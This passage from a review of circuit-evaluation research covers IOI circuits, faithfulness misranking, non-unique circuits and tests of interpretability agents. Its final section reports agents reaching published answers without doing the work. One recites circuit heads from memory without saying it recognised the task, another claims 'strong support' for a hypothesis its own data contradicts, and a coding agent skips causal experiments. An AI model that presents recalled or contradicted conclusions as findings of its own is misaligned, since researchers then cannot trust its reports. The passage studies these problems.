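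That perfect overlap is partly a result of starting the search from the original circuit. The researchers got better evidence by repeating path patching on the new sentences, where the same name movers and S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects.

Their experiments also partly explain how the model still succeeds on these sentences, which the original account could not. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the intact model. The model's logit difference on DoubleIO sentences also depends on word order: it is 2.83 when "Mary" comes first in the opening clause and 1.20 when "John" does. The researchers link this to previous-token head 2.2, which responds more strongly to whichever name comes first, but they leave a fuller explanation for later work.

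### The model's own mistakes

GPT-2 small sometimes gives the wrong name on ordinary IOI sentences. An account of what the model does should cover these errors too, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tests whether circuits give the same wrong name. It compares only the logits of the two names in each sentence. The test uses all 884 of the 100,000 test sentences that the model got wrong, plus a sample of 10,000 that it got right, and measures how often each circuit chooses the same name as the model.

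| Circuit | Ablation | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Published, 26 heads | Resampling | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Published, 26 heads | Learned constants | 100.0% | 10.0% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Mean | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Mean | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Resampling | 97.8% | 51.4% |

When the model chooses the wrong one of the two candidate names, the circuit either repeats the error or gives the right answer. Under mean ablation, the published circuit repeats about 15 per cent of the model's errors and corrects the rest, whereas random guessing would repeat half. The circuit repeats still fewer with the "learned constants", although the researchers trained these replacement values to bring its output as close as possible to the model's.

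Errors might be hard to reproduce simply because the model makes them by narrow margins, so a small disturbance can change the answer. To check this, the researchers paired errors with correct answers given by nearly the same margin. The published circuit still reproduced 94.9 per cent of these correct answers but only 14.8 per cent of the errors. Narrow margins explain much more of the gap in some of the study's other tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions.

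To find what the circuit was missing, the researchers searched through 3,574 possible additions, each restoring one head at one token position, and selected 63. They then tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, on which the model made 225 errors. The expanded circuit agreed with the model on 169 of these errors (75.1 per cent), up from 32 (14.2 per cent) for the original circuit. Agreement on the model's correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent.

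The additions more than triple the circuit, from 26 head-position pairs to 89, so some improvement was likely anyway. Random additions of the same kind brought error agreement to between 17 and 41 per cent. A general push towards the repeated name, set to lose the same number of correct answers, brought it to only 20 per cent. The 63 additions therefore capture something about particular sentences. But their effect on correct answers was less stable than the main test suggests. In a further check on 5,200 sentences, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers' limit of 0.5.

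Much of the missing information concerns the object in the sentence. For example, the model completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The restored heads pass information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which then steer the name movers less effectively. The researchers took the 137 newly reproduced errors and replaced what the restored heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of the errors. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. They don't know why words like "bone" cause these errors.

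A second route begins with five heads in the first layer, which change how the model represents the correct name and make it harder for the name movers to find. Inserting only this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Automated methods could in principle learn such influences from enough errors. The researchers gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, which raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

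### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to judge individual circuits and to choose between them. Geng and colleagues tested whether it is a good way to choose. All six researchers also worked on *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, so the two papers are not independent.

They compare two circuits of equal size. Q is the share of held-out prompts on which a circuit gives the model's answer, and F is its faithfulness, which is higher when the circuit's full output distribution is closer to the model's. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the one with the lower Q, a *misranking* occurs when

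Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

They made circuits to compare by replacing edges in the published IOI circuit, from a single edge up to 75 per cent of them, with random edges from outside it. They always measured Q with resampling but measured F with each of three ablations. The table gives the misranking rates for IOI, with the average loss in Q from choosing the worse circuit in brackets.

| Comparison | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
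|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit against an altered one | 4.4% (0.33 points) | 33.9% (6.60) | 3.9% (1.52) |
| Two altered circuits | 6.1% (2.75) | 24.7% (6.27) | 19.5% (14.99) |

The 4.4 per cent is less worrying than it looks, because a loss of 0.33 points in Q is one answer in 300 (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement activations). Three of the four rates for mean and zero ablation are higher than those for resampling, but the rates partly measure whether mean and zero ablation agree with resampling, and Miller and colleagues had already shown that they often don't. Q is an ablation score, so a high Q doesn't prove that a circuit is right, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

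Misranking also occurs in InterpBench, where the correct circuit is known, so an error in a hand-worked reference can't explain it. Across ten of its models, resampling misranked between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent of pairs of altered circuits. Zero ablation did far worse. In one model, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the true circuit and an altered one, with an average shortfall of 61 points.

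The problem affects real searches too. Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods many times on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. Under resampling, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. A researcher could therefore reject the better circuit because of its score.

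Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to *context distortion*. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it handles unusual inputs. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals at the same places outside both circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used to find the restoration and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

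This is good evidence that altered inputs contribute to misranking, but 96 out of 100 overstates how easy the errors are to fix. The search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, and only one had to succeed. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not have computed. It would help to know how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

### How 99, 15 and 80 per cent fit together

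Geng and colleagues report that the published IOI circuit matches the model's answer on 99 per cent of held-out prompts, while *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* finds that the circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. These results are compatible because the model made only 225 errors in 26,000 sentences, or about 0.9 per cent. A test on 100 prompts would include about one error on average, so a circuit could miss every error and still score around 99 per cent. The mean-ablation figures for the 26 heads give an overall agreement of about 98.8 per cent, even though the circuit reproduces fewer than one in six of the model's errors.

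Rare errors don't explain the whole difference, however. Geng and colleagues used resampling, and in the other study the 26 heads agree with only 91.2 per cent of the model's correct answers under resampling. But Geng and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads and used a single sentence template with "Mary" first. Miller and colleagues found that testing edges raises the scores, which probably explains part of the gap.

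*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy for GPT-2 small itself, at 79.7 per cent of IOI sentences. The likely reason is a stricter definition of success. In the studies above, the model succeeds if it ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks "the" or "her" above both. If "Mary" has to be the most likely token in the vocabulary, accuracy must be lower, and Wang and colleagues found that the correct name gets only 49 per cent of the probability on average. Differences in the sentences could also contribute. Under the stricter definition, many failures would come from the model not predicting a name at all, which the published circuit was not meant to explain.

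### The case for the circuit

No re-test suggests that Wang and colleagues picked the wrong heads. In the study by Geng and colleagues, replacing a random fifth of the circuit's edges lowers its agreement with the model from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing half lowers it to 53 per cent, close to chance for a choice between two names. With the same number of edges, the published circuit also matches the model better than the average circuit from any of the four automated methods they ran.

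Nainani and colleagues also found support for the main roles, since path patching on sentences with two repeated names led them back to the same heads. The model's mistakes depend on these heads too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* inserted only the changed output of the S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries, and the original circuit then reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. The circuit seems to contain the parts that select the name but lack some of the inputs that can make them select the wrong one.

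One can also argue that a circuit only needs to explain how the model succeeds at the stated task. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, and the model ranks the two names correctly in more than 99 per cent of their sentences. On this view, the effect of "bone" is interference from outside the task, and the explanation is clearer without it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* instead holds that a circuit must reproduce the model's errors if it is to explain the model's behaviour. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. The published circuit explains well how the model can find the right name, but it predicts the model's failures poorly.

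Scoring a method against the circuit tends to obscure this difference. Five first-layer heads contribute to the model's mistakes, and two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, are in the published circuit because of what they do at the second "John". If a method reported all five for their effect at "Mary", those two would count as correct, while 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 would lower its precision, even though it had found the same influence in each.

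## Is there only one correct circuit to find?

Scoring a method by its overlap with a published circuit assumes that the network has one correct circuit for the task. If it has several, a method can return a correct one and still get a low score. Researchers have shown that very small networks can have several correct circuits for one task. In language models the evidence is harder to interpret, because an unreliable search can also return different circuits.

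### Two paths that do the same job

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes a model with two identical paths, either of which is enough to produce the output. A simple example is a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1. Neurons a and b both copy x, and the output is 1 if a + b is greater than 0.5. Deleting either neuron doesn't change the output, because the sum only falls from 2 to 1 when x is 1 and stays at 0 when x is 0.

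The circuit through a and the circuit through b are therefore both perfectly faithful, although they share no edges. If the reference answer is the circuit through a, a method that returns the circuit through b scores zero for both precision and recall.

The result also depends on how researchers search. Most methods start from a normal run and remove signals, which is called *noising*. A noising search such as ACDC keeps only one of the two neurons. *Denoising* starts from a run on an altered input and restores signals. If the normal input is 1 and the altered input is 0, restoring either a or b brings the output back to 1, so this search finds both neurons. If the output instead required a + b to be greater than 1.5, removing either neuron would break the network, but restoring one at a time would have no effect.

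### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. An explanation is an algorithm built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, together with the neurons that carry it out. The paper calls the tests' failure to single out one explanation *non-identifiability*. Its first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

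The researchers searched in two ways. The first began by locating circuits. They ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

One experiment started with two algorithms for computing XOR and was a search for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A candidate passed if copying its activations from one run into another always changed the output as expected under the algorithm. The search found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

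In an example from the paper's appendix, one neuron has two valid labels. Its activation is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, below −0.003 when both are 1, and in between when they differ. With a cut-off at −0.003, the neuron is "on" unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. With a cut-off at 0.321, it is "on" only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. The neuron is labelled NAND in half of the circuit's 24 interpretations and NOR in the other half.

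Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from describing a three-level neuron as a two-level gate. Saying that the neuron tracks how many inputs are 1 would cover both labels. Other interpretations barely differ. The first two on the list are the same for every hidden neuron and differ only in whether the output uses one or both neurons in the layer before it. The circuit search also didn't test for minimality, so the 85 may include the same circuit with and without an idle neuron. The totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations, but NAND and NOR are still conflicting claims about a neuron's role, and both pass the tests.

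When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The researchers had expected this reduction because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

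They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. But those layers have at most three neurons each, so the result provides little evidence about ambiguity in the rest of the network.

### How much circuits vary between runs

Three of the same researchers, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), then studied language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, they argue that a circuit is an estimate based on a sample of prompts. Researchers average each edge's activation-patching score over many prompts and select a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. Another sample gives slightly different averages, and this can change which edges are selected.

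An edge's score varies a lot between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often close to half its mean. With EAP, the fast approximation to patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see how this affects whole circuits, the researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. They ran EAP-IG on each and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index:

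J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one of them)

The average Jaccard similarity was 0.561 across three models and three tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. If one were the reference answer, the other would have a precision and recall of about 72 per cent, even though the method, model and task were the same. Circuits overlapped more when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799).

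These figures don't show that a model has several correct circuits. The circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per cent of inputs on average, so many of them were poor. The researchers themselves distinguish the instability of estimates, which their experiments measure, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data.

Their most extreme results are even less informative about correct circuits. On IOI, two versions of the method found circuits in a one-billion-parameter Llama model with an overlap of only 0.071. But the circuits had six and nine edges, and both disagreed with the model on 69 per cent of inputs, so it isn't surprising that they differed.

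The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, which is still a sensible practical recommendation.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Researchers can show that different circuits are equally good only by testing what the circuits do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a form of induction. The model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to supply the sixth. The researchers divided the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that drew from all four.

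They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did three runs on each model in each of the five conditions, sampling new words for every run, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the gap was statistically significant in every model. This does not necessarily mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. The researchers took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one condition. These extra edges helped almost as much with the other conditions' words as with that condition's own (see the table), which suggests that they do little that is specific to those words.

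| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own condition | Accuracy gain, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by no more than 3 points.

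The edges shared by all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy, and the largest model had the lowest figure. Edges shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent in the four models above 70 million parameters. The often-quoted "shared core" therefore consists of edges shared by most conditions, and many of them are missing from one or two.

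Repeated runs on the same band give more direct evidence of interchangeable circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three runs. Yet in every model, circuits worked about as well on the words from another run as on the words from their own run.

The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, with almost no difference between copying within a band and copying across bands. This test doesn't depend on ACDC, so it supports a shared mechanism even if the search is unreliable.

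Some of the circuits are not fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words got 92.1 per cent right on common words, but circuits found with common words got only 71.7 per cent right on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger, with more edges. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found that circuits worked well across frequency bands, but did not find this asymmetry.

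### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

Failing to find a difference means little if the tests couldn't have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. A token at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to use. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised rule, while ablating MLP layers did the reverse.

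The researchers then ran the usual tests on those six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate components. The control doesn't show that they would detect a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text.

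Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide how much they differ. *Source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. For example, if a circuit includes a single edge from an early head, that head can send its output to every later component. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected.

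For the edges shared by all five conditions, accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation, by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. Edge-level evaluation can also give the higher score, as it did for the published IOI circuit.

### Why models have redundant circuits

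One source of redundancy is *self-repair*, in which later components compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are another example.

Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head adds 1. If removing the first head raises the later head's contribution to 3.5, the total falls only from 4 to 3.5. A method that measures importance by removal would give the first head a score of 0.5 instead of 3. A small change in the prompts could then determine whether the search keeps that head.

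Self-repair differs from the two-path example because a backup component may do most of its work only after damage, whereas neurons a and b both do the job in the intact network. A circuit that contains the backup but not the original head could therefore be faithful while describing something the intact model doesn't do. Its low overlap with the reference would then reflect a real error in the circuit.

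Bayat Makou and colleagues have good evidence that ACDC is unstable and that several subgraphs can perform equally well. They don't claim to have shown that the intact models use several independent pathways. Showing that would require ablating particular combinations of circuits.

### Different circuits for different prompts

A model may also use different circuits for different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco et al., 2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt on which the model chose the right name. Its method follows the signals that determine where attention heads attend, and needs no patching. The circuits fell into families that matched the format of the prompt.

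In GPT-2 small, for example, the circuits differ depending on whether "Mary" or "John" comes first in the opening clause. Name mover head 9.9 does the same job in both cases but responds to different signals. A score based on heads would count 9.9 as a match and miss this difference.

A published circuit that covers both word orders may therefore combine more than one route to the answer. A method applied only to sentences with "Mary" first may correctly leave out some of the reference edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco's team didn't test whether the circuits for one format also work on another, so it isn't clear how much the differences affect performance. But the evidence for these differences is stronger than a mismatch between two edge lists, because it includes the signals that the same head receives.

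Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied IOI in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the algorithm remained stable while the components carrying it out fluctuated. This suggests that a reference answer for IOI can describe the algorithm correctly at several stages of training even if its list of heads is correct at only one. However, Tigges and colleagues compared heads rather than edges, and didn't test whether the changes in components affected what the circuit did.

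### What this means for scoring

Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for scoring individual edges than for claims about the algorithm. Two equally large circuits from the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with an overlap of 0.385 would share about 56 per cent of their edges. If one ACDC run were scored against another on the same band, its precision would therefore be only about 56 per cent. It would be unreasonable to expect a new method to match ACDC's output more closely than ACDC itself does.

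Both runs could still support the same account of copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges shared by all conditions connect a disproportionate number of previous-token and induction heads. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern are in this shared part. In the models above 70 million parameters, the weights of such heads also show the expected connection to earlier previous-token heads. A reference answer that described these roles would apply to other runs much better than one that listed every edge from a single run.

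Scoring could allow for this by treating interchangeable parts as alternatives. In the two-path example, a method that found either neuron would get credit for explaining how the network produces its output, and a separate score could record whether it also found the other. For automated references, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This removes edges that the search picked up by chance, but it could also remove two equally good paths if neither appeared in most runs.

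Claims about algorithms have the same problem. In the XOR networks, more than one algorithm passed a causal test. The rival accounts of modular addition also differ on how the network combines its inputs, and allowing for alternative edges wouldn't resolve this difference.

### Could better criteria single out one answer?

Some of the ambiguity may come from weak tests. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proposes combining noising and denoising, then sorting the edges into three types:

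- Edges found only by noising form AND gates, in which every input is necessary.
- Edges found only by denoising form OR gates, in which any one input is enough.
- Edges found by both form ADDER gates, in which each input adds to the effect.

For the two-path network, this would give one answer containing both neurons and the fact that either is enough. The paper also tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small. Removing one edge from an OR gate changed the output little, while removing one edge from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. This is good evidence that the distinction applies to real models, but the classification depends on how many edges each search returns. If one search returns far more than the other, some ADDER edges get the wrong label. The paper handles this by making the two circuits about the same size, a convention that may not suit every task.

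Recording all the redundant paths could settle many questions about where a computation happens, but it wouldn't determine whether the neuron in the XOR network computes NAND or NOR. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because Méloux and colleagues found that several candidates remained after selecting for sparsity. They suggest stricter rules based on *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Under these rules, an explanation would have to account for all of the network's states, and leaving out components would need a justification. They don't test whether this would leave only one explanation.

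They also consider that a unique circuit may not be necessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe a system differently but make the same predictions. An interpretability researcher who wants to predict or control a model might likewise accept two circuits that work equally well for that purpose. A published circuit would still be useful for comparison, but someone scoring a new method would have to test any circuit that didn't match the published one before marking it wrong.

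## Can AI research agents be judged by whether they repeat published findings?

The algorithms that researchers score against hand-worked circuits return heads or edges, and people still have to explain what each one does. Some researchers now give the explaining to *agents*, language models that run experiments on a network and write up what they find. Researchers can test an agent by checking whether it arrives at the published explanation, but a language model, unlike a search algorithm such as ACDC, was probably trained on the IOI paper.

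Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind and compared its explanations with those in six published analyses. The agent did fairly well, but much of their paper, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, explains why that result means less than it seems to.

### The agent and its scores

The agent, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts for a task and one component of a circuit that people have already located, such as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, and must explain what the component does. It can inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and apply the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output directly into scores for words, as if it came from the model's last layer. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and requests more experiments, often on sentences it has written itself. It averaged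 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. The agent then sorts the components into groups with similar functions.

The researchers compared this with a *one-shot* system, in which the same model receives a fixed set of results from the same tools and writes its explanation in a single pass.

| Model | Task | Published groups | Attention heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 | None |
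| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 | None |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects (recall the colour of an object in the prompt) | 3 | 27 | None |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 | None |
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking (recall which object is in a given box) | 4 | 64 | None |

The first circuit has 18 heads instead of 26 because the researchers left out the backup name movers.

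Another model, GPT-5, acts as judge. It reads each explanation and picks the closest of the published descriptions for that circuit. There are three measures:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose explanation the judge matches to the right published group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* does the same for the agent's groups. If the agent puts three name movers and one S-inhibition head together, and the judge matches the group's description to the name movers, the group scores 75 per cent. The measure is the average over groups.
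- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the explanations. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whichever way gives the most overlap, and counts the share of components that end up in the right place.

Both systems scored fairly high on these measures, though neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent scored about as well as the one-shot system, so designing its own experiments did little to raise its scores.

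The judge can also match an incorrect explanation to the right description, because the explanation only has to be closer to that description than to the others. Greater-Than has only two descriptions, one for a group of attention heads and one for a group of MLP layers, so an explanation that merely mentions attention would probably get a head into the right group.

### Published labels that don't fit

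When the agent disagreed with a published label, the label was sometimes inaccurate. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 samples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label was about IOI sentences, so this check doesn't settle whether it is right, and they give no figure for other heads for comparison. But the result suggests that the label is at best partial.

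Their evidence from entity tracking is stronger. The published analysis puts 40 heads in a single group that fetches the correct object, but 28 of them attended most to that object on fewer than half of 500 prompts. Head 15.5 fits the description well, attending most to the correct object on 90 per cent of prompts. Head 24.5 did so on only 17 per cent, and the logit lens showed its output favouring one of the wrong objects in 66 per cent of cases. An agent that described head 24.5 accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published analysis.

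Some of the labels also overlap. The Pythia circuit puts a "negative name mover" head and a "negative copy suppression" head in separate groups, though both lower the score of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues had shown that a negative name mover in GPT-2 small, head 10.7, mostly does copy suppression. The judge may therefore have to choose between two descriptions of much the same behaviour.

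### Matching the label without doing the work

The three measures depend only on final explanations. In one run on head 9.9, the agent tried different verbs, swapped the order of the names and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, which fits the published label of name mover. Because patching didn't transfer specific names, it also concluded that the head carries information about position rather than the name itself. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the head copies names. A judge choosing the nearest label would probably still count the explanation as correct, and the experiments with companies, which go beyond the published account, wouldn't raise the score.

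Haklay and colleagues regard this kind of experimenting as the agent's main advantage over the one-shot system, and other studies that score agents differently do find an advantage. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* that repeated testing gives better explanations of a model's internal features than a single pass, by several measures of quality.

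In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small networks with known mechanisms. HyVE observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it correctly described what 75 per cent of the circuits compute. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent without the testing stage and to 57 per cent without the observation stage. With the weakest of the four models they tried, testing added only 1 percentage point.

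The researchers also gave 31 of these tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the same model. It described 76.7 per cent of them correctly, the same share as HyVE. But when the researchers read through its work, they found that it had run a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network. This is the clearest evidence that one can tell little from a correct answer about how an agent reached it, even when the agent hasn't seen the answer before.

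### Reciting the circuit from memory

Haklay and colleagues tested for memorisation by asking Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, giving it one example sentence and no tools or web access. Claude listed all 16 heads in five of the published classes, with their roles. Its only errors in these lists were two extra heads in the duplicate-token class. In its working notes, it also wrote that the model should predict the repeated name, which is the reverse of the task. This mistake suggests that it was recalling the head numbers rather than working them out.

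GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less well. It correctly identified head 10.7 as a negative name mover but wrongly described the head as suppressing the subject rather than the right answer.

None of this was obvious from the agent's ordinary output. Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the heads, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, although one explanation from the one-shot system called head 9.9 a "name mover". Its explanations also didn't match the paper's perfectly. A researcher who read only the explanations could easily have concluded that Claude had worked everything out from the experiments.

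Claude didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit and couldn't name its heads, but it proposed a procedure broadly like the published one, in which early heads link objects to boxes and later heads retrieve the object for the box being asked about. Any sensible solution would need similar steps. An agent can therefore get credit for an informed guess even when it hasn't memorised the published finding, particularly when the judge has only a few descriptions to choose from.

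### Shuffling the evidence

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the results of the IOI experiments before passing them on. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

(1 − α)·original result + α·shuffled result

At α = 0 the results are intact, and at α = 1 they are pure noise. Both systems did much worse once α was above about 0.7. This is good evidence that they weren't just reciting the paper, because a system that did so would do equally well at every α.

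Below that level, performance barely changed. This could be a sign of memorisation, or the pattern could still have been visible. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.6, "Mary" keeps about 0.36 and some random word gets about 0.54. If the next prompt has a different shuffle, the right name again gets about 0.36 and a different random word comes first. After a few prompts, it would be easy to see that a name from the sentence is always near the top. The threshold of 0.7 may therefore depend more on how much noise the tools can tolerate than on how much Claude remembers.

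The experiment also can't distinguish reasoning from a mixture of reasoning and recall. Claude could recognise from the results that a head copies names, then repeat the paper's description from memory. Noise would disrupt the recognition, so the score would fall even though the explanation came from memory. The agent's instructions also require it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, which could make it follow bad data even when it remembers the right answer. A better test would renumber the heads within each layer, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but makes the remembered numbers wrong. This would still miss an agent that remembers only the list of roles, and not which head performs each one.

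An agent can also reach the expected conclusion even when its own evidence contradicts it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, asked an agent to replicate ten published analyses, including IOI, induction heads and modular addition. In the IOI run, the agent reported that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit had kept −4.2 per cent of the model's logit difference, so on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The researchers suspect the agent was repeating what it remembered of the original work. That is plausible, but their prompt also stated the hypothesis, so the agent might have taken the conclusion from there.

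### Swapping weights instead of matching labels

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, the model should behave much the same after they exchange weights. The measure treats two parts of a head separately. The query and key weights (KQ) determine where the head attends, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes. The researchers swap each part between two heads and measure how far the model's predictions move:

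distance(h₁, h₂) = ½·(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap. It is zero if the predictions are identical. The researchers average it over 40 prompts for each task.

They then score a grouping of heads with the *silhouette score*. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

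s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the grouping's score is the average over heads. A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the next scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

The two systems' scores in the table are averages over runs. The last column is a rank correlation, which shows whether groupings with higher silhouette scores also agree better with the published groups.

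| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot | Correlation with published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

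The published groups score far higher than random ones on every task, so the measure detects something real and gives some independent support to the published groupings. But most of the scores are low, and on the coloured objects task even the published groups score almost zero.

On Pythia-160M the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. The measure may have failed, or the published groups may be wrong, since this is the circuit with the doubtful previous-token head. Four of its seven groups also contain only one head, and by convention a head on its own gets a silhouette score of zero. The researchers check the new measure against the same human labels they had just found unreliable, so when the two disagree, they can't tell which to believe. The best of 15 runs on Acronyms scored 0.30, well above the 0.16 for the published groups, but that could reflect either a better grouping or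 luck.

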